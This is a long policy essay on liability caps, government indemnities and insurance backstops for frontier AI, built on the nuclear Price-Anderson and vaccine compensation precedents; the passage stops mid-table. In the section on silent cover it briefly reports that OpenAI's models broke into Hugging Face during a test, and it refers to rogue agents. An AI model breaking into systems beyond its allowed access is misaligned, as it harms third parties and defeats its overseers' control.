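# Liability Caps and Government Indemnity for AI: The Nuclear and Vaccine Precedents

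## What liability caps and government indemnities do

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total damages that courts can make a firm, or a whole industry, pay. A government indemnity is a promise by the state to pay what somebody else owes. The United States has used such arrangements for decades, in a 1957 law on nuclear power and in a compensation program for vaccine injuries that dates from 1988. Some insurers, researchers and companies now want similar terms for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their proposals are hard to compare, partly because people use "cap", "indemnity" and "backstop" interchangeably, though they mean different things. The differences are easiest to see by starting with what happens to a loss when no special law applies.

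### How a damages claim works

A person harmed by someone else can sue for damages, which are money to make good the loss. Tort law governs most such suits. The claimant must show that the defendant caused the harm and how large the harm was, and usually also that the defendant was negligent, meaning that it took less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken in its place. A defendant who loses pays from its own assets or through its liability insurer, which pays only up to the policy limit. Most disputes end before judgment in settlements that lawyers draft with no expert inquiry into what went wrong, as Dattani et al. (2026) complain in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*.

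Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, however careful the firm was. Courts apply it to activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives two examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*: rubble from a neighbor's blasting, and a neighbor's pet tiger that bites off a hand. The neighbor owes compensation in both cases, even after taking reasonable precautions. Suppose that an AI developer runs every test known to the field and its agent still corrupts a hospital's records. The hospital recovers nothing under negligence unless it can identify a lapse by the developer, whereas under strict liability the developer must pay if the hospital can trace the damage to the agent.

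Negligence is hard to prove in a young industry because no one has settled what reasonable care requires. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that most people harmed by AI in the United Kingdom face this obstacle, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Legislators can make claims harder still by requiring proof of recklessness or intent, so that a firm that was only careless owes nothing.

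Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them makes firms more careful, though how much more is disputed. An essay in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, ranks tort law below administrative regulation as a way to govern frontier AI but still gives it a supporting role.

### One loss under four arrangements

Suppose a developer's model causes $10 billion of harm and the developer has enough money to pay. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If no special law applies and a court finds the developer liable, it pays the $10 billion.

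If the legislature caps the developer's liability at $1 billion, the developer pays that amount and the victims bear the other $9 billion in losses. The cap cancels most of the developer's debt but does not itself provide money to anyone.

With an indemnity, the developer still owes the full $10 billion, but the government has promised to pay everything above the first $1 billion. The portion a firm covers itself or through its own insurance is called the retention. The result for the developer is the same as under the cap, but victims receive the full $10 billion, and taxpayers pay $9 billion of it.

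A backstop is public money that pays losses above what private insurance and industry funds cover. Suppose the developer again bears the first $1 billion of a $10 billion loss, and the law also requires every frontier developer to pay a retrospective premium, due only after an accident at any one of them. These premiums form a $5 billion industry pool, and the government pays the remaining $4 billion. An indemnity covers what a particular party owes, whereas a backstop covers losses above a particular amount. One statute can do both, so the two terms are often confused.

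A no-fault fund compensates injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless, and the money usually comes from a levy that the industry or its customers pay in advance. If the fund covers little beyond medical bills and lost earnings, it might pay $7 billion of the $10 billion. The developer pays nothing after the event, and it paid the same levy as its more careful competitors.

| Arrangement | Developer pays | Industry pool or levy pays | Government pays | Victims bear | Victims bear if they cannot prove negligence |
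|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cap at $1 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Indemnity above $1 billion | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Backstop above $6 billion | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| No-fault fund | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

*Billions of dollars, for an invented $10 billion loss.*

As the last column shows, an indemnity pays only what a firm owes. A firm that wins its case owes nothing, so under a negligence rule even a generous indemnity can be worth very little to victims. The same is true of a backstop that pays only when the firm is liable, as this one does. Only the no-fault fund pays whether or not the firm is liable.

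Capping liability and compensating victims are separate decisions, and an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do the first without the second. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that it would free frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the bill has no measure to enforce it. In effect, the bill would cap liability at zero, but only for the largest disasters. A developer could owe damages for a $900 million loss but nothing for a $10 billion one, and nobody else would pay the victims.

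Compensation schemes can also work without capping liability. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after Provisional IRA bombings had driven reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) out of the market. It keeps commercial property insurable against terrorism without limiting anyone's liability. A legislature could likewise create a fund that pays victims at once and then sues the responsible firm to recover the money.

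### Firms that cannot pay, and firms that need not worry

The example assumed a developer rich enough to pay. A firm is judgment-proof when it owes more than its assets and insurance can cover. Victims never receive the excess, and the firm has no reason to take precautions against it, since bankruptcy is equally bad for the firm however large the excess is. Insurance may not close the gap. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its share sale that the insurance industry may lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. One reason is correlated loss, in which a single cause, such as a fault in a widely used model, produces many claims at once. An insurer can absorb unrelated claims spread over time far more easily than thousands on the same day.

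If neither the firm nor its insurers can pay, people may expect the government to rescue the firm or its victims even though no law requires it to. This expectation is an implicit bailout, which the firm gets free and without conditions.

Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Every form of insurance creates some, and private insurers limit it by making customers bear part of each loss (a retention), charging risky customers more, and inspecting them. Free government protection includes none of these measures unless the statute provides for them.

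Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a liability cap need not create moral hazard. Bankruptcy already limits what any firm can pay. If the law sets the cap well above that limit and requires the firm to insure up to it, the firm has more at stake than under unlimited liability, and its victims can collect more. The argument is sound if both conditions hold, but the first has become harder to meet. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites press reports of a valuation near $2 trillion for Anthropic. A cap that would have exceeded what a small laboratory could pay may be far below what a company of that size could pay.

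### The nuclear and vaccine laws

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers had declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. Each plant operator carries private insurance, and all operators owe retrospective premiums after an accident at any one plant. A rule called channeling directs all claims, or their cost, to the operator. The law caps total liability. PolicyRisk says any compensation above the cap is for Congress to decide, while CSIS says the federal government backs both the insurance and the premiums.

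The vaccine program is a no-fault system funded by a tax on vaccines. People with a covered injury must apply to the program before they can sue the manufacturer, and they can receive compensation from it without proving that anyone was careless.

### Who wants similar terms for AI

OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April 2026. A year earlier, it had proposed that the federal government give liability protections to companies that voluntarily let the government review their models (Insurance Journal, 2025). Unnamed industry officials have called for a federal liability backstop, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop on the nuclear model and introduce it in stages. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also starts from Price-Anderson,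 as does the sketch in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report whose 37 co-authors come from insurers, brokers, AI companies and research bodies. Several of these proposers have a stake. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the July report, sells AI insurance, and the CSIS paper received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensed-auditor scheme the paper recommends. Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Weil told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible". Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, expect a private market to develop and consider the worry about insurability exaggerated or unwarranted. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would instead make it easier to sue AI developers. EconoTimes'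 *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the party was preparing bills on company liability after November's midterm elections.

### Subsidy or governance

Critics see such laws as a subsidy to established firms. A firm with capped liability pays less for insurance and looks safer to investors, while victims or taxpayers bear the losses above the cap. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) suggests that the largest laboratories' public warnings are meant to prepare for such a deal, in which they become too big to fail. The article offers little support for this guess about motives beyond the laboratories' incentive to seek the deal. Supporters of government involvement provide better evidence. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the 2002 federal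 terrorism insurance program works in practice as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

Supporters say that these laws make a catastrophic risk governable because they attach money and oversight to it. Compulsory insurance turns a remote and uncertain liability into an annual premium. It also gives insurers a reason to inspect, and Trout points to the specialized engineers whom nuclear insurers send into plants. Dattani, Trout and their co-authors want frontier developers to form a mutual insurer, owned by the firms it insures, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes oversight without an insurance fund. Developers who accept certification by government-authorized private bodies would gain protection from tort liability for their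 customers' misuse. An AIUC employee asks in a post for LawAI whether insurers would reduce harm or merely shield their clients with legal maneuvering.

Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without the law. If courts could collect full damages from the firm, a cap would save it money. If the firm would go bankrupt and leave the public to pay, a law that requires developers to buy insurance and pool money in advance would make them pay more than they otherwise would. A Lawfare article proposes a third option, with neither a cap nor public money, in which frontier developers would jointly owe whatever one of them cannot pay. It is modeled on the state associations that cover claims when an insurer fails.

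The text of a bill often shows whether its liability cap is a subsidy or part of an exchange. SB 3444 requires a published plan but no payment, so it is hard to see it as anything other than a subsidy. Trout's scheme combines the cap with strict liability and compulsory insurance, so the firm gives something up in return. But his 2024 paper covers only catastrophic losses that are still insurable. Common Dreams has a fair point that only rules applied before deployment can help with harm too large for anyone to pay for.

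A judge of any proposal has to answer these questions, roughly in this order, since the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

1. Is the loss beyond what private insurers can cover, or have they simply not learned to price it yet?
2. Who pays each part of a loss, in what sequence, and what must the victims prove first?
3. Did similar protection help the nuclear and vaccine industries to grow, or would they have grown as much without it?
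4. How much is the protection worth in money, and which firms receive it?
5. What keeps a protected firm careful?
6. How much of a loss should the firm, the industry and the government each carry?
7. Which of these points does the bill settle in its own text, and which does it leave for after the accident?

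## Testing the claim that AI catastrophes cannot be insured

Anyone who proposes a backstop for AI should first show that private money would run out. The nuclear law followed an insurance shortage in the 1950s, and the vaccine program followed one in the 1980s. The evidence of a shortage for AI is patchier, partly because people use "uninsurable" for three different situations. In the first, no insurer will sell cover at any price. In the second, insurers will cover only a small fraction of what the customer might owe. In the third, a firm has little insurance but could pay the damages from its own assets, so its victims do not need a backstop.

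A short sum tells these cases apart:

shortfall = damages owed − insurance − money the firm can raise after the accident

Suppose a developer has $300 million of insurance, about what OpenAI reportedly has, and could raise another $5 billion (an invented figure) to pay damages. If it owes $1 billion, its insurers pay $300 million and it pays the other $700 million, so there is no shortfall even though the firm is badly underinsured. If it owes $10 billion, the shortfall is $4.7 billion. If it owes $100 billion, the shortfall is $94.7 billion, and ten times as much insurance would reduce that only to $92 billion. Most of the published evidence is about insurance alone.

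### Nine criteria for an insurable risk

The insurance industry usually judges whether a risk is insurable by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in a 1982 book. The Geneva Association (2025), the industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. In the table below, the first five criteria are actuarial (whether an insurer can price the risk), the next two concern the market, and the last two concern law and society.

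| Criterion | What insurance needs | Geneva's view of generative AI | Outright failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses happen by chance, at a predictable rate | Hard to judge without systematic testing | No |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the largest loss | One failure could disrupt services on a massive scale | Yes |
| Average loss amount | The typical loss is moderate | Misinformation and fines can make it very high | Yes |
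| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate from | Little data now, enough in the medium term | No |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify safeguards, and the riskiest firms want the most cover | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover the cost, and customers can afford them | Uncertainty pushes prices up, which hurts small firms | No |
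| Acceptable coverage limits | Limits are high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Consistency with public policy | Society accepts the insurance | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable | No |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | No |

Geneva marked the three failures red, five other criteria yellow and one green, and called the scoring subjective. CSIS relies on these marks in its case for a backstop. Its key judgments list loss frequency as the third failure, which appears to be a slip, since the body of the paper gives average loss amount, as Geneva does. The difference matters to a legislator because a problem with loss frequency would resolve itself as claims accumulated, so it would be a weak reason for a permanent law.

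Public money remedies only one of the three failures, the maximum possible loss. A backstop from Congress would not give insurers more information about how their customers use AI. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collected little data on customers' AI use. Insurers also cannot examine the most capable models when developers restrict access to them. CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic failure and proposes licensed auditors to remedy it. That diagnosis suits CSIS's funder Fathom, which promotes such auditors, but Geneva reached a similar view and also recommends audits and certification.

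The average loss is hard to estimate partly because different kinds of loss are grouped together. CSIS lists four losses that it attributes to the same fault, a system confidently generating false content: 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada, $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million claim against Google and a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic. Only the Air Canada and Google cases fit that description. Arup lost its money to criminals who impersonated its executives with deepfake video, and Anthropic settled over copyright. An insurer that priced fraud, copyright and chatbot errors separately would face a much narrower range of losses within each category.

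The remaining criterion is the maximum possible loss, which Geneva marked red. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Better data would help an insurer estimate such a loss but not pay for it. However, Geneva was scoring the AI that ordinary businesses use, and drew on a survey of 600 business customers. Its red mark is a reason to look closely at frontier developers, but the evidence about them has to come from other sources.

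### Exclusions and silent cover

Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard optional exclusion to drop generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injury and damage that a business causes to others. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts widely used policy forms, offers the exclusion. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported on April 23 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might remove coverage.

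An insurer might never use an exclusion it has had approved, so the filings show how many insurers want the power to refuse AI claims but not how many policies exclude them. AIG told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, that it adopts ISO's forms automatically, and it has said that it has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers this autumn that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh is paid to find cover for businesses, so it has a reason to object, but it can also move a great deal of business to other insurers.

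Another CSIS figure makes the gap in coverage look larger than it is. Geneva adapted a table from the broker Aon that compares 14 kinds of AI harm with eight types of business policy, and CSIS counts exclusions in 90 of the 112 combinations. But an employment policy isn't meant to pay for a patent claim, and a business needs only one policy to cover any given harm. In the same table, general and product liability policies still cover bodily injury and property damage, which would make up much of the harm in a physical catastrophe.

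Most AI cover today is silent, meaning that the policy does not mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the silent share of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) at over 90 percent as of March 2026. The Wall Street Journal attributes a similar figure to Aon, whose staff helped write that report, so the two figures are hardly independent. A business with silent cover is insured, but its insurer charged nothing for the AI risk, may dispute the claim, and can remove the cover at the next renewal. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. CSIS reports that security executives then advised companies to check how their policies define "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

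Some of this uncertainty is already disappearing. According to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the broker Willis found that professional liability insurers moved from silence on AI to either explicit cover or outright exclusion in the year to January 2026. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mapped 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that some threats were insured, some were excluded, and some were neither explicitly covered nor excluded. They identify the failure of a model shared by many customers as the new problem for insurers.

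*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from RAND, a nonprofit that sells no insurance, draws on AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and the filings of admitted insurers, whose policy forms state regulators review. It also identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause accumulated losses across several lines of insurance. Most of the incidents involve misinformation and most of the lawsuits concern intellectual property, so they are a poor guide to the cost of, say, a failed power grid. The filings also omit some of the new AI cover, because specialist insurers in the surplus-lines market, which takes on unusual risks, generally do not need approval for their forms.

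### Limits far below the exposure

Insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but only in small amounts. Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and AIUC each offer up to $50 million, and the specialist Armilla offers up to $25 million. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. The industry has the capital to insure much larger risks but has committed little of it to AI. CSIS notes that a single large company can buy several billion dollars of property or marine cargo insurance.

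George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's policy, says insurers lack the capacity for frontier model providers. Their accounts are consistent with each other and with the policy limits on sale, but Lewin-Smith gains if buyers think AI cover is scarce, and Aon earns money from the search for cover.

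Anthropic warns in its registration statement that insurers may lack the capacity and expertise to cover a catastrophe, the National Law Review reports. It also warns that it may be unable to buy cover for certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Anthropic does not report a refusal by an insurer in either warning. Companies also list risks generously in these documents, because disclosing a risk makes it harder for shareholders to sue over the loss. The statement is better evidence that Anthropic expects to bear some large losses itself than that catastrophes cannot be insured, because Anthropic tells investors in it that it may face significant uninsured losses.

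A legislature could get stronger evidence by asking developers which insurers they approached, what limit they requested and what price they were quoted. Without those answers, nobody outside the deal can tell whether $300 million was all that insurers would offer OpenAI or all that OpenAI wanted to buy. A high price, unlike a refusal, might be the correct price for a dangerous activity, and a backstop that lowered it would then be a subsidy.

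### What a developer could pay by itself

Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's entire reported AI insurance cover, from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly explored captives, insurance subsidiaries that a company funds to cover its own risks. A captive sets money aside for claims, which helps victims if the parent later fails, but it brings in no outside money unless it buys reinsurance.

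Large developers can therefore cover their liabilities without insurance, but it is hard to say up to what amount. A developer's market value consists mostly of expected future profits, and a catastrophe would reduce those expectations just as the claims arrived. A company that could easily raise $20 billion in a normal month might fail to raise $5 billion after its model had caused a disaster. The lower figure is the relevant one, so a regulator has to test the developer's balance sheet under the conditions that would follow an accident, much as bank supervisors test banks against a recession.

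Smaller firms are in a weaker position. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other providers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Someone outside the contract whom the model injures can still sue OpenAI. But a hospital or software firm that builds on the model must bear most of its own losses or insure them under policies that may soon exclude AI. The insurance shortage may therefore be worse for users of frontier models than for their developers, and a law that protected only developers would not fix it.

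### Whether the market will catch up

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are optimistic about private insurers because they think "silent" policies, which do not mention AI, already cover much AI liability, and that explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They want courts to expect that growth and to treat each kind of liability separately, so that doubts about whether insurers will cover copyright claims, for instance, do not become doubts about whether they will cover injuries. Anat Lior, a law professor, similarly says in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that malpractice insurance already applies when a doctor uses AI.

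Recent growth in AI insurance supports those who expect insurers to take on these risks. Testudo began selling AI cover in January 2026, and in June the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. China's state-controlled insurer PICC is piloting cover for claims that AI-generated content infringes copyright or harms someone's reputation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that businesses could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers pool incident data and agree on standards. AIUC sells AI cover and maintains one of the competing standards, so it has reason to call the present gap in cover both serious and closable. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and its index of AI use by about 350 percent a year, or roughly 80 percent fewer incidents for the same amount of use by the end of the period. AIUC calls these data too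 noisy for strong conclusions, and the same report finds that the worst single incidents are getting more severe.

CSIS objects that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that AI will not allow that much time. It also argues that a breach at one company does not spread to every other company running the same software, whereas a model defect could. The second objection is too strong because cyber insurers already face correlated losses. CSIS itself cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update to conventional security software disrupted companies around the world.

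A bigger problem for Abraham and Sharkey is that cyber insurers exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, attacks by states and "war-like acts", and set low limits for other catastrophes. The cyber market has thrived on ordinary breaches but leaves out most of the extreme events that a backstop would address. If the $16.6 billion is a year's premiums, a $100 billion loss equals about six years of them. Deloitte forecasts that the AI insurance market will reach $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032, and at that rate it would take about 21 years to total $100 billion, though insurers would owe only the part of the loss that their policies covered.

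Abraham and Sharkey's advice to sort liability by type also helps identify the harms that are hardest to insure. The Australian consultancy Privcore had already sorted the harms of generative AI into four categories by the number, size and correlation of claims. It judged two very likely insurable and another less affordable to insure. Only the fourth, with many large and highly correlated claims, might fail Berliner's criteria. On this view most AI liability needs no public money. Abraham and Sharkey can be right about most of the market, but that does not answer the argument for a backstop.

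### A $100 billion disaster

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the most cited estimate of that extreme case. In its worst case, an AI disaster does about $100 billion of direct damage and then costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Insurers who never priced the risk suddenly withdraw their AI cover. Companies that need insurance to satisfy lenders or customers stop using AI, regulators restrict it, and investors pull out. Nobody has assigned a probability to this sequence, and Rosanes rightly calls it a scenario, not a forecast. Some people in the insurance industry think such warnings are overstated and point to AIUC's commercial interest in them.

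The report arrives at trillions by analogy: if AI catastrophes resemble the cyber catastrophes that other researchers have modeled, lost output could quickly reach that scale. It also draws a comparison with the attack of September 11, 2001, after which insurers excluded terrorism and construction projects stalled for lack of cover. The report puts the cost of that attack at about $150 billion in today's money, of which $56 billion was direct loss of life and property. The total was less than three times the direct loss, far below the multiple of 20 or more that the AI scenario needs.

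Two things could justify a larger multiple. The federal government stepped in after 2001 and limited the damage, and the American economy now depends heavily on AI, whose leading companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. But as the report says, AI investment could collapse without any accident, for example if profits disappointed. A liability backstop would pay as much of the $100 billion as somebody owed and might persuade insurers to keep selling, but it would not compensate anyone for lost output. Insurers also become less likely to withdraw suddenly as they write exclusions in advance, which the report recommends for catastrophic AI losses. Users of AI and the people they harm would then carry those losses from the start.

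The report's more useful number for a legislator is $50 billion, the size of AI catastrophe above which it expects private markets to provide virtually no cover. It expects limited cover below that. The aftermath of the 2001 terrorist attacks supports a threshold somewhere in that region. Insurers bore more than $40 billion of losses, as Rosanes notes, and then restricted terrorism cover until governments stepped in. Still, the $50 billion figure is a judgment based on comparison with past disasters. The report asks Lloyd's, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and the US Federal Insurance Office to commission models of AI catastrophes, which could replace that judgment with an estimate.

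The claim that no insurer will sell coverage is plausible above that line, where no developer could be sure of paying for the losses alone. Between that line and the few billion dollars that the richest developers could probably pay themselves, insurers sell too little coverage, and the amount may change every year. A law that commits public money to this lower range should require its sponsors to prove at each renewal that the shortage still exists.

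## Tracing who pays for a nuclear accident under the Price-Anderson Act

In 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million of public money for damages from any one nuclear accident, on top of $60 million from private insurers. Today insurers and reactor owners would have to pay up to $16.3 billion after an accident at a large power reactor, and the federal government no longer indemnifies those reactors. Several AI proposals start from the Price-Anderson Act, so it matters which version they copy.

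### Why companies stayed out in the 1950s

Nuclear power was a federal monopoly until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build and run reactors under federal license. According to Chief Justice Warren Burger's 1978 Supreme Court opinion, a consortium developed an experimental plant, but it soon became clear that the profits were uncertain and the risks large. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, spokesmen for the utilities and for the makers of reactor parts told Congress that they would not take part unless the law limited their liability. Parts makers had as much reason to worry as utilities, because one faulty valve could lead to claims exceeding the company's value. Since these witnesses stood to benefit from a limit, their testimony cannot prove that they would have stayed out without one.

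Insurers had their own difficulties, according to a draft report to Congress that Christopher Hanson approved in *SECY-21-0072* (2021) as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. A single accident could be catastrophic, nobody could confidently predict its likelihood, there were few reactors to spread the risk over, and premiums would bring in little money. The Geneva Association found some of the same problems in generative AI. Nuclear insurers responded by forming pools, in which many companies each took a small share of every reactor's risk. Together they could offer $60 million in coverage.

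Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act on September 2, 1957, to make sure that victims could collect money and to remove the threat of enormous claims that was keeping private companies out of nuclear power. The Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million, and a government indemnity would cover the next $500 million. If an accident had caused $2 billion of damage, victims could have counted on 28 cents for each dollar they lost.

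The government charged very little for this protection. The fee, still in the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, is $30 a year for each megawatt of a plant's heat output. The operator of a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would pay $90,000 a year.

### How industry money replaced federal money

Congress renewed the Act in 1966, just before it expired, and overhauled it in 1975. The 1975 amendments required every reactor owner to pay a retrospective premium of $2 million to $5 million per reactor after a serious accident at any plant. They also cut the government's $500 million indemnity by a dollar for each dollar of required private protection above $60 million, so the public share fell automatically as insurers offered larger policies and utilities opened more reactors.

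By 1978 the owners of 63 reactors would have paid $315 million of a $560 million loss, insurers $140 million, and the government $105 million. In November 1982 the commission licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty premiums of $5 million came to $400 million, which with $160 million of insurance covered the whole $560 million and effectively ended the federal indemnity for large reactors. After that, additional reactors raised the cap, since there was no federal share left to reduce.

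| Date | Private insurance | Industry pool | Federal indemnity | Liability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million (63 reactors) | $105 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million (80 reactors) | None | $560 million |
| 2018 | $450 million | $12.4 billion (102 reactors) | None | $12.8 billion |
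| 2025 | $500 million | $15.0 billion (95 reactors) | None | $15.5 billion |

*For one accident at a large reactor. The last two caps leave out a 5 percent surcharge on the retrospective premiums.*

The 2018 figures come from the Congressional Research Service (2018). Most of the growth between 1982 and 2018 came from a 1988 amendment that raised the maximum premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor and linked it to inflation. The amendment also added the surcharge and a procedure for asking Congress for more money when losses exceed the cap.

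In 2005 Congress raised the maximum premium to $95.8 million, roughly the 1988 figure adjusted for inflation, and later increases have also followed consumer prices. Each reactor's obligation has therefore hardly changed in real terms since 1988. But the number of operating reactors has fallen from 110 in 1996 to 94 now, so the pool has lost real value, which can happen to an industry pool without any vote in Congress.

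Congress has extended the Act's expiry date from 2025 to 2065, a renewal that Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024), a law firm's note, describes as "the change of a single number". Expiry would affect only new plants, because reactors already covered keep their protection for as long as they operate. The authority to cover new reactors lapsed at the end of 2003, and Congress restored it in August 2005.

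Each earlier renewal gave Congress an occasion to review and amend the law. The 2024 change also postponed, from 2021 to 2061, the next required report on whether the Act should continue. A legislator copying the nuclear model for a fast-changing technology would have good reason to leave out such a long wait for review.

### The layers today

The owner of a reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity must buy the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. That amount has been $500 million per site since January 1, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3 percent of the coverage. A single insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the policies.

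Once claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total. (The 95 are the 94 operating reactors and San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which still belongs to the pool.) If claims and legal costs exceed that too, each owner pays a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor, which adds up to about $750 million. With the first $500 million, the total is $16.3 billion.

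That total is also the liability cap. For large reactors, Congress has replaced a fixed figure with the sum of the coverage insurers will sell and the payments the statute requires from owners, so every dollar under the cap has a designated payer.

The $15 billion pool, however, consists of promises to pay after an accident. The U.S. Code caps how much an owner must pay per reactor each year. The current cap is $24.7 million, or about $2.3 billion a year from all owners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, collecting the full pool would take more than six years. The commission can also let a company in financial difficulty pay more slowly, with interest.

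To pay victims in the meantime, the commission must ask Congress for the money or, if Congress has approved it, borrow from the Treasury. The owners' premiums would repay the advance with interest. Court-authorized legal costs also count toward the cap, which can leave less money for victims.

### Who can claim, and what they must prove

An accident might be the fault of the operator, the reactor's designer, a parts supplier or a repair contractor. Without a special rule, victims would have to work out whom to sue, and each of those companies would need its own catastrophe insurance. Price-Anderson channels the cost of all claims to the operator. Victims can still sue the supplier of a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool pay what the supplier owes, and one cap covers the combined liability of everyone the Act protects. This gave parts makers the protection they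 had asked for in the 1950s.

Channeling has a drawback for people who live near reactors. Because Price-Anderson covers nuclear claims, all other property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents. A family that loses its house to contamination cannot turn to its home insurance if the pool runs out.

In an ordinary nuclear incident, defendants can still argue that they were not at fault. For an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the Act's term for an incident with a severe release of radiation, the commission can write terms into operators' insurance policies and indemnity agreements that waive several defenses. Under these terms, defendants cannot argue that they were not at fault, that the claimant's own conduct contributed to the harm, or that they are immune as a charity or government body. They also cannot object that a claim is too late if the victim sued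 within three years of learning, or having reason to learn, of the injury and its cause. Until 1988 there was also a final deadline of 20 years after the accident, which could have shut out people whose cancers took longer to appear.

In effect, the waivers impose strict liability up to the cap. They don't help people who deliberately caused their own injuries or who failed to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. Claimants must also still prove causation. Someone who develops cancer 15 years after a release must show that the radiation caused it, which is hard when the same cancer occurs in people with no exposure.

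Claims can go to a single federal court in the district where the accident happened, even if victims first sued in state courts. If the judge finds that claims could exceed the cap, insurers and owners cannot pay out more than 15 percent of the cap without the court's approval. The court then adopts a plan that divides the remaining money among injuries, property damage and illnesses that may appear years later.

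### A $2 billion accident and a $100 billion accident

Suppose one large reactor releases radiation, courts find the whole loss payable, and every reactor owner pays its premiums on demand. This example leaves out legal costs.

| Who pays | $2 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
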